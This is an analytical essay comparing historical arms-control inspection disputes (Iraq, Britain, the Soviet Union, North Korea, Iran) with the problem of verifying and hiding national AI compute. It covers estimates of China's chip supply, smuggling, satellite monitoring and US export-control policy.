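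Iraq could accept only limited inspection because the United States was also trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman draw on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who argued that Iraq obstructed inspectors to protect the regime. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also kept him alive, so inspectors who investigated the concealment would also learn about his protection. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site where a search for weapons could also expose Saddam's security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. These discussions are strong evidence of motive because the speakers had no foreign audience to persuade.

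### Spying through the UN

Saddam had good reason to be suspicious of the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams, and in January 1999 American newspapers reported that officials had admitted the United States collected intelligence through UNSCOM. It is less certain that the CIA used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters, and Coe and Vaynman say only that this was reported.

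In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. Their targets included the security organisations whose buildings the inspectors had been trying to enter. Inspections may have supplied some of the targeting information, but the overlap does not prove it, since American intelligence had other sources.

American officials mostly failed to see how much the inspections threatened Saddam. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), American analysts came to assume that the regime always deceived inspectors because it had weapons to hide. A few pointed out that Iraq might also be deceiving them to protect Saddam. Coe and Vaynman note that the intelligence agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq still had weapons programmes rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was good at concealment, so analysts did not treat the lack of direct evidence as a sign of innocence.

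### Was Saddam bluffing Iran?

An older explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons. He gave this some support in 2004, when the FBI agent George Piro questioned him in captivity. Saddam called the threat from Iran the major reason he had not let inspectors return, according to The Irish Times' *Saddam saw Iran as main enemy, records suggest*. The interview notes appear in the National Security Archive's *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (2009).

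Coe and Vaynman reject this explanation and write that Koblentz found no evidence to corroborate it. That seems too strong given Saddam's own words, although as a prisoner he had reasons to present himself as his country's defender. His answers also mix two kinds of secret. He said Iraq could not afford to look weak, which suggests a bluff. But he also said that inspectors "would have directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage", as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam’s Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran* reports. This fear of exposing targets would have made sense even if Iran had known that Iraq had no chemical or nuclear weapons.

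The two accounts may also describe different periods. Saddam was explaining why he kept inspectors out after they left in 1998, while Koblentz's argument mainly concerns the obstruction before that. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iran was the main reason Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, but that finding does not show why he blocked inspectors.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) gives a third explanation. Iraq's leaders could not decide how much to reveal, because further admissions made sanctions relief unlikely and continued denial kept the sanctions in place. They also had trouble controlling their subordinates. Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's description of a seminar on the same research, also titled *Cheater's Dilemma*. If some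 of them obstructed inspectors on their own initiative, not every refusal reflected a judgement about the regime's safety.

### Would full inspections have prevented the war?

The last months before the 2003 invasion cast doubt on Coe and Vaynman's conclusion that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. In November 2002 the Security Council demanded access to all sites. Iraq let inspectors back in and they found no stockpiles, but the United States still invaded the following March.

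Coe and Vaynman argue that more thorough inspections could have satisfied Washington, since the Iraq Survey Group later searched the country at modest cost. But that search took place after Saddam had fallen and with an occupying army in place. It shows that a complete search was physically possible, but not that any government could have allowed one and stayed in power. Proof of disarmament also would not have satisfied American officials who wanted Saddam gone for other reasons. The trade-off explains Iraq's obstruction in the 1990s better than it explains the American decision to invade.

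### Britain's bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspections, and restrained the building of large warships for over a decade.

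Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because conscription could expand an army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections because it wanted to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The Allies knew that inspections could work, because they had supervised German disarmament closely after the First World War.

Britain refused to let inspectors in, even though it was one of the world's strongest powers. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know about it. The First Lord of the Admiralty, the navy's political head, called this shortage the "bareness of the cupboard".

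British ministers were particularly worried about what France, a friendly country, would learn. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked it, and the ministers feared that inspections would show the promise to be worthless. Britain would have lost a partner's trust if its bluff had been exposed. In Coe and Vaynman's model, by contrast, the danger is that the inspector will use what it learns to do better in a conflict. The United States had a worry closer to the model, that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

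The British case suggests that strong states can need secrecy too. Britain was strong overall but weaker than others believed in the things inspectors would count. This supports the claim that states have reason to hide whatever their rivals and allies overrate. The evidence is good because it comes from confidential cabinet papers rather than public excuses.

### Counting silos from space

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union rejected most American proposals for inspections. According to a secret American paper from 1963, the main Soviet concern was military, because access to Soviet territory might reveal targets and improve the chances of an American strike on Soviet weapons.

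In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their current levels, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused. American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections, because inspectors might learn about the design of American warheads and the devices that helped them get past missile defences, but they saw no other way to check Soviet compliance.

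In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I). It limited launchers, such as silos and submarines, rather than missiles, because satellites could count only the launchers. Neither side had to admit inspectors. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) also credit satellite surveillance with making inspections unnecessary for some agreements.

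Better satellites probably helped, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The United States had been photographing Soviet missile sites from space since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal failed. The Soviet Union had another reason to refuse in 1964, since a freeze would have locked in its inferiority. By 1972 it had caught up in numbers. The two cases differ in both monitoring and relative strength, so they cannot show which mattered more.

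### Missiles on trucks

Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time.

American officials later realised that the inspection plan could let Soviet inspectors learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The CIA recommended against any on-site inspections. Critics inside the government called the plan "Fruit Loops" because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The final treaty allowed short-notice visits to certain sites and permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory on each side.

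The Soviet leadership also changed its mind. In August 1986 the head of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, told the Politburo that inspections of conventional forces would expose the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. According to Coe and Vaynman, these leaders had concluded that the army was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that exposing this would embarrass officers without changing the balance of power. Mikhail Gorbachev may even have welcomed inspections as a way to supervise his own military.

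Soviet officers had described secrets that protected their careers as secrets that protected the country. A foreign government would have had trouble telling the two kinds apart, and so did the Soviet leadership for many years. The change coincided with Gorbachev's wider reforms and his wish to spend less on arms, so a new view of the risks probably only partly explains the treaty.

### North Korea's list of sites

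North Korea has resisted inspections at two stages, first over access to suspected sites and later over providing a list. In 1992 it gave the IAEA an initial declaration of its nuclear material, but the plutonium figures did not match the inspectors' measurements. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two more sites, where it suspected North Korea was storing nuclear waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

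After Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Singapore in 2018, American officials sought a full declaration of North Korea's weapons and facilities but did not get one. According to press reports, the North Koreans had objected that such a declaration would amount to a list of targets.

North Korea's refusals to declare its nuclear weapons are well documented, but fear of attack is only a reported motive. That motive is plausible because a declaration would reveal locations that a small nuclear force depends on hiding. But a state that wanted to keep undeclared weapons would also refuse, and could give the same reason. An offer to prove how many weapons it had without revealing where they were would be better evidence that North Korea feared an attack.

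### Iran's accusation against the IAEA

The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme provided for close monitoring of its reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman explain this by the trade-off, since easy access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future war. They cite a 2015 article by the political scientist Austin Long titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

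In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of having passed information to Israel, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. The accusation is hard to assess. Inspectors had recorded what was at each declared site, which could have helped an attacker, but the main locations were already public and Israel had its own spies in Iran. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France had revealed the underground plant at Fordow, which their intelligence services had been watching. Evidence that Israel had hit a target only inspectors knew about, or that it had obtained IAEA records, would support the accusation more strongly.

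Even if it is false, the accusation could make other governments less willing to admit inspectors. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host refuses inspections if it expects its rival to exploit what they reveal, so an agreement can fail before any inspector has misused anything.

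## How much of a compute shortfall can be hidden

Inspectors threaten a state only if they would learn something it has hidden. A state can hide a small missile force because launchers move and shelters look alike. Its AI chips seem harder to hide, because they come from a few factories and run in buildings that draw as much power as a city. But to judge how strong the state is in AI, a rival also needs to know what the chips are doing, how efficient the state's methods are and which models it has not released.

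### Counting the chips

Researchers measure compute in H100-equivalents, named after a chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips, data centres and models, defines the unit in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* by the H100's theoretical maximum of 1,979 trillion 8-bit calculations a second.

American compute is fairly easy to estimate because the companies that own it disclose a lot. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* cites Epoch data showing that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022, so the five companies owned about 14 million. These estimates still contain some error. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI puts their capacity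 at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Analysts have estimated Chinese compute from both supply and demand. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and foreign cloud access. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much compute China's AI services and research need. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later counted the same kinds of supply, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (2026). China also announces its own total, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) reported from a conference in Hunan province.

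| Estimate | Date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | End of 2025 | about 14 million |
| China, from supply (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | 2.7 million |
| China, from demand (ChinaTalk) | April 2026 | 2.8 million |
| China, official total | September 2026 | about 2.6 million |
| China, from supply (Institute for Progress) | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million |

The official total is 2,592 exaflops, or 2,592 billion billion calculations a second. The official figure for June 2025 counted 16-bit calculations, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). If this total does too, it equals 2.6 million H100-equivalents. It presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress include in their estimates. The estimates also go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles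 every nine months, according to Epoch AI.

ChinaTalk's two analysts reached similar estimates without sharing their numbers until both had finished, but the demand estimate depends on a guess about how much of the time chips are busy. The analyst calculated that Chinese workloads would keep 558,000 H100-equivalents busy, and assumed that the average chip is busy 20% of the time. Assuming 15% would raise the total to 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and assuming 30% would lower it to 1.9 million. The analyst conceded that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

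### Why the Chinese total is uncertain

Smuggled chips are among the least certain parts of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers had diverted about 282,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Two cases make up almost 90% of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia counted at its sites.

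Some of those chips may never have reached China, and investigators have probably missed other smugglers. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is 520,000. At a detection rate of 80%, the total is about 160,000, and at 10% it is 1.3 million. Epoch considers rates from 10% to 80% plausible, though one of its footnotes gives the top of the range as 60%. Its central figure of about 25% draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling.

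Epoch also used the black market inside China to estimate smuggling, multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The low figures give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ones give 1.8 million.

The central estimate is 530,000 based on the indictments and press investigations, and 700,000 based on evidence from the black market. Epoch combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either method gives alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. Several of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

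By Epoch's figures, China had also made or legally bought about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips bring the total inside China to between 1.5 and 2.8 million, so the five American companies owned five to ten times as much compute. Smuggling makes the size of China's shortfall uncertain by a factor of about two, but the shortfall certainly exists.

### Factories, customs records and satellites

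Outsiders can estimate how many chips a country makes by looking at the supply of the parts that limit production. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

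A factory can more easily hide its yield, the share of its chips that work. Heffernan reports in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that the Center for a New American Security put the yield of China's main chip foundry, SMIC, at 26% for the process that Huawei uses, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC. If SMIC's true yield were 40%, the same number of silicon wafers would produce about 50% more working chips.

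Customs records show where imported chips go, and Epoch used them with production data to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The records also reveal some of the smuggling. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. Selling these chips is legal inside China, which may be why importers declare them there. Beijing could make this method useless by publishing less trade data.

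A large data centre is very hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to follow the construction of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Satellite cameras can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves a coloured smear. Epoch treats smears on the cooling towers as a sign that a building is operating, and also looks for water vapour and parked cars. A local government notice revealed that another building was nearly ready.

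Epoch estimates that the site's computers draw 170 megawatts, enough for about 130,000 American homes. It puts the site's compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site. The photographs show power and cooling but not chips, so Epoch also had to rely on company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the racks are. A state could still try to hide a shortfall by building halls and leaving the racks empty, but it would also have to run the fans to make the halls look in use.

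Observing one site closely reveals little about the national total. Horinger holds less than 2% of the compute that the Institute for Progress attributes to China. Chinese officials count 52 centres with more than 10,000 AI chips each. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

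Hidden compute is therefore more likely to be spread across many ordinary buildings than housed in one giant one. Scattered chips have been less useful for training the largest models, but this may change. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes as a worst case that developers will be able to train across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

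### Rented chips and how a state uses its compute

Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centres. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could have access to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents this way, and concludes that nobody knows the real figure. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's compute. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, but it has since changed its model.

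This secret is unusual because China does not control it. American cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their billing records would show who rents it. The US government could demand those records, and American rules issued in November 2026 already press foreign data centres to identify their customers.

Even a perfect count of chips would not show what they are used for. Harack and colleagues expect satellites and spies to reveal the broad shape of another state's investment in compute and power, but not the details of its computations. National totals are also a poor guide to how much compute goes into the best models, because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, according to Epoch AI.

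Suppose a leader has seven times as much compute as a laggard and uses 10% of it to train its best models. A laggard that used 70% of its compute for training would match the leader's training compute, and its data centres would look the same from space. This is an extreme case, and it would be hard to hide because the laggard would have to take chips from paying customers, who would notice. Many of the chips would also be the wrong type or in the wrong place for training. But a smaller shift could go unseen and could matter more than a large error in the count of chips.

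### China and the Top500 list

The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, using benchmark results that operators submit voluntarily. Accounts differ on when China withdrew. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says that China stopped submitting results in 2023, after years of American export controls. But in 2022 a Chinese scientist said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. insideHPC (2025) dates the withdrawal to 2017, probably because that was the last time a Chinese machine led the list.

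Jack Dongarra, who helped found the ranking, said in 2024 that China had faster machines than the American ones at the top of the list. He thought China withheld the results because it feared tougher American action, according to Asia Financial. insideHPC called this the consensus theory and noted that China's own list of its top 100 machines also left out the largest. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from an anonymous scientist and well-informed outsiders, so it does not establish what Beijing intended.

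If Dongarra is right, China was hiding its strength because it feared countermeasures, as in Green and Long's cases. Teng's argument, however, is about states that want to look stronger than they are.

According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), China returned to the list in June 2026 with LineShine, a Shenzhen machine that took first place at 2.198 exaflops, ahead of California's El Capitan at 1.809. LineShine uses processors designed in China, so publicising it revealed less that Washington could cut off. Dongarra inspected the machine himself, according to World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that China hoped to convince the world that export controls are useless. By November 2026, TOP500 had received no report of another big Chinese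 system.

The list is a poor measure of AI compute. LineShine has no specialised AI chips, and it came fourth on the benchmark closest to AI work, with less than half of El Capitan's score. Most companies with large AI clusters don't enter the ranking, and Goodrich thought that LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies did. American companies stay off the list too, so China's absence from it didn't show that its AI compute was weak.

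### Companies that admit to a shortage

Chinese companies have spoken openly about lacking chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been a problem for him, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, said in June 2025 that the company's chips were a generation behind American ones. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published his remarks, so Beijing was evidently not trying to suppress every admission of weakness.

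Other statements are more boastful. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

Fearon's point about claims that are easy to make applies to complaints as well as boasts. A company might say it is short of chips because it wants subsidies, looser export controls or an excuse for a weaker model. Companies with plenty of chips complain too, so a complaint shows only that a company wants more chips than it has. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2025 that the company had run out of chips, yet Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024.

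Spending is better evidence, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu have to report theirs to shareholders. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites Goldman Sachs projections that the five big American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, while those three Chinese companies and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would invest about $102 billion. That ratio of 7.5 to one is close to the ratio of about seven to one in the customs data. The match is partly luck, since the money also pays for buildings and other equipment, but the two figures come from separate records. Beijing would have to restrict both trade statistics and company accounts to hide the rough size of the shortfall.

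### The dispute over DeepSeek's hardware

It is much harder to tell how many chips a single company has. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the export controls of the time. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours over eight weeks. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation.

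Both figures could be right. The number of chips in one training run does not include those a company uses for experiments, other models or serving customers. DeepSeek said its published cost for V3 left out earlier research. In 2025 it acknowledged owning some older Nvidia A100s, which it had used in preparatory work for another model. A company can therefore publish a true figure that makes its stock of chips look small.

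Officials and companies also disagree about whether DeepSeek obtained chips illegally. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official did not publish evidence, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in avoiding tighter controls.

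DeepSeek's use of Chinese chips is unclear too. The press has widely reported that it trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Hugging Face found no mention of this in DeepSeek's model documentation. Such omissions are common. Hugging Face found no sign of the hardware behind at least 40% of top models. A leaked transcript of remarks by Liang covers both Huawei's systems and DeepSeek's own compute, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Private remarks can be better evidence than a press release because the speaker has less reason to impress outsiders.

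Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that six leading models from four Chinese companies show signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to ChinaTalk. Chinese companies can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. If his method is sound, a company that releases a model also reveals what kind of chip it used. But this is one person's analysis, and it does not show how many chips the companies used.

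### What a released model gives away

The unravelling argument applies well to models, because a company with a good model wants customers to know it and can prove it by releasing the model for anyone to test. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so rivals can examine the models closely without help from the Chinese government.

The gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences, and the best Chinese model scored 1,464, according to Heffernan. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. But a joint American and British assessment of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model released in July 2026, found it significantly worse than the latest American models at cyber tasks.

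The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind American ones. Heffernan reports that the institute used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The institute calculated that the American advantage in training compute, about 16 to one, should have produced a gap of 13 months. It attributed the smaller actual gap to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. China rejects American accusations that its companies do this maliciously.

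These figures show why the lag between models is a poor guide to the compute gap. A ratio of 16 to one is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute gap adds about 3.25 months to the lag before distillation. The table shows which compute gaps would fit the same 6.5-month lag, assuming this rate holds for gaps of every size.

| Share of the lag that distillation removes | Lag without distillation | Compute gap |
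|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9.3 months | about 7 to 1 |
| 50% | 13 months | 16 to 1 |
| 70% | 21.7 months | about 100 to 1 |

Better algorithms would make it even harder to estimate how many chips a laggard has from the models it releases, because it could get the same results with less compute. So a released model proves what a laggard can do but not how many chips it has. Its ability to serve customers is better evidence of its chip supply, because a company short of chips has to ration access, raise prices or turn users away.

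Customers can learn nothing from a model that a company has not released. The Institute for Progress warns that the gap between the models a leading company uses internally and those it sells could grow if AI takes over more AI research. It recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor other countries' AI compute without those countries' cooperation.

### Which secrets resemble a hidden missile

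An attacker trying to destroy a missile force has to find every hidden missile, but a rival deciding whether to pressure a state needs only a rough count of its chips. Even an estimate of China's compute that is wrong by a factor of two is good enough to show that China has far less than the United States.

| Part of AI strength | Main evidence available to a rival | Closest military comparison |
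|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Trade data, factory limits, company accounts | The number of Soviet missiles in 1961 |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, local filings | Missile silos |
| Smuggled chips | Indictments, black-market sellers, gaps in trade data | Mobile launchers, though each chip matters far less |
| Rented chips | Records of foreign cloud companies | None, since foreign companies hold the secret |
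| Split between training and use | Spies, cuts in service to customers | Hidden missiles |
| Algorithms and unreleased models | Spies, leaks, departing staff | Hidden missiles |

Algorithms and unreleased models most closely resemble hidden missiles. They take up almost no space, a state can copy them to many places, and one surviving copy preserves the whole capability. But they are useless without chips to run them, and the more widely a state wants to use them, the more it depends on data centres that its rivals can find.

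## Whether a revealed shortfall would invite pressure or attack

The United States already knows that China has far less compute than it does, so Beijing can hide only the size and causes of the shortfall. Hiding these details would still be worthwhile if a rival would exploit them. The fear is that when a state reveals its shortfall, its rival will lower its estimate of that state's strength and then impose sanctions, demand more in negotiations or attack.

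American controls on chip exports are the best evidence of how a rival acts, because officials have had to explain most changes to them in public.

### Why the United States tightened and loosened its controls

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible. The next month the Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, citing their use in Chinese weapons and military planning. Nvidia then designed slower chips that fell just under the limits, and in October 2023 the department tightened the limits to cover those chips too.

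In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after the second round of controls. Nvidia told investors that the government was worried the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The restriction came three months after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, whose quality had surprised Washington.

The government reversed the decision in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also said the reversal was part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump called the H20 obsolete and said that China already had an equivalent.

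In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that officials thought the risk acceptable because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and Trump never agreed to let it sell China the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

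A January 2026 rule required officials to consider each application to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China instead of presuming that they should refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the rule's conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the number shipped to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

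Beijing then kept most of the chips out. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Levi Li, 2026) reported that by July the United States had licensed more buyers but deliveries were still negligible. In August Beijing let in the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak computing speed, so those chips would have added about a fifth to the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributed to China in April. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* explains the restriction as an attempt to reduce China's dependence on American technology.

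In mid-November 2026 the United States tightened its controls again, this time on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in American rules. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

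The bureau's announcement said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China, but did not say why. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures to the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

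### Strength, dependence and trade

When they tightened the controls, officials said they were worried about what China might build, or about chips it was obtaining despite the rules. None of these changes followed news that China was weaker than Washington had thought. Similarly, after China's Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest supercomputer in 2013, the United States stopped Intel in 2015 from supplying chips to upgrade it, citing research on nuclear weapons. That experience may help explain why China later withdrew from the Top500 list.

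The stated reasons may not be the real ones. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for months for the H200 decision, and both decisions to allow sales came during wider trade negotiations with China. An official who wanted a trade deal could cite whichever estimate of Chinese strength made the chips seem harmless. Internal assessments written before each decision would be better evidence, but they are secret.

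China's weakness still mattered, because export controls hurt only a state that can't make or buy enough chips elsewhere. A country that imported all its chips would be easy to pressure this way even if it had plenty of compute, while one that made its own would not be, even if it had a severe shortfall. Fear of Chinese strength gave Washington a reason to use export controls, which could work because China depended on foreign chips.

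To avoid this kind of pressure, Beijing would do better to hide its dependence on particular foreign parts than the size of its shortfall. Instead, it has tried to reduce that dependence, even turning away chips that its companies wanted. Its willingness to worsen its compute shortage in this way suggests that it worries more about another cut-off than about a temporary shortage.

### The same shortfall supports opposite policies

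Kessler himself estimated in testimony to Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He also warned against taking comfort from the low figure, because China was catching up quickly. Six months later, the US government decided to allow sales of the H200 to China.

The AI company Anthropic drew a more aggressive conclusion from the gap. It called the export controls "incredibly successful" and urged the government to strengthen them in a May 2026 statement quoted by Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. It said stronger controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector and help America lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This is the clearest example of treating a Chinese shortfall as a reason for more pressure. But Anthropic does not set American policy, and it competes with the Chinese companies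 that the controls hold back.

Every estimate of Chinese strength has been useful to both sides of the American debate.

| If China appears to be | Case for restricting chips | Case for selling chips |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind | The controls are working, and stricter ones could make the lead last | Older chips will not close the gap |
| Nearly level | More chips could help China to overtake | China can use Huawei's chips anyway, so American companies should have the sales |

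A laggard that reveals its shortfall therefore can't predict whether it will get more pressure or less. American agencies already watch Chinese chip production closely, so an official Chinese figure also might not change their estimates much, particularly if they suspected that Beijing had chosen it to influence them.

### Harder terms, easier agreement

A leader that is sure of its lead can demand more in a negotiation. Suppose two states are competing for AI advantages worth 100 in total, and racing would cost each 15. If both believe the leader has a 60% chance of winning, the leader expects 45 from racing and the laggard 25. An agreement to stop racing saves the 30 they would have spent, so both gain from any division that gives the leader between 45 and 75, including an equal split.

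Suppose the laggard reveals that its real chance is only 20%. The leader expects 65 from racing and will refuse an equal split. The laggard expects 5, so the two can still agree on any division that gives the leader between 65 and 95.

| | Leader expects from racing | Laggard expects from racing | Leader's share in a possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard's chance believed to be 40% | 45 | 25 | 45 to 75 |
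| Laggard's chance known to be 20% | 65 | 5 | 65 to 95 |

Secrecy is valuable to the laggard here because the laggard could get 50 from an equal split while the leader overrated it, but no more than 35 once the leader knew the truth. Disclosure worsens the laggard's terms, but the two sides can still reach an agreement.

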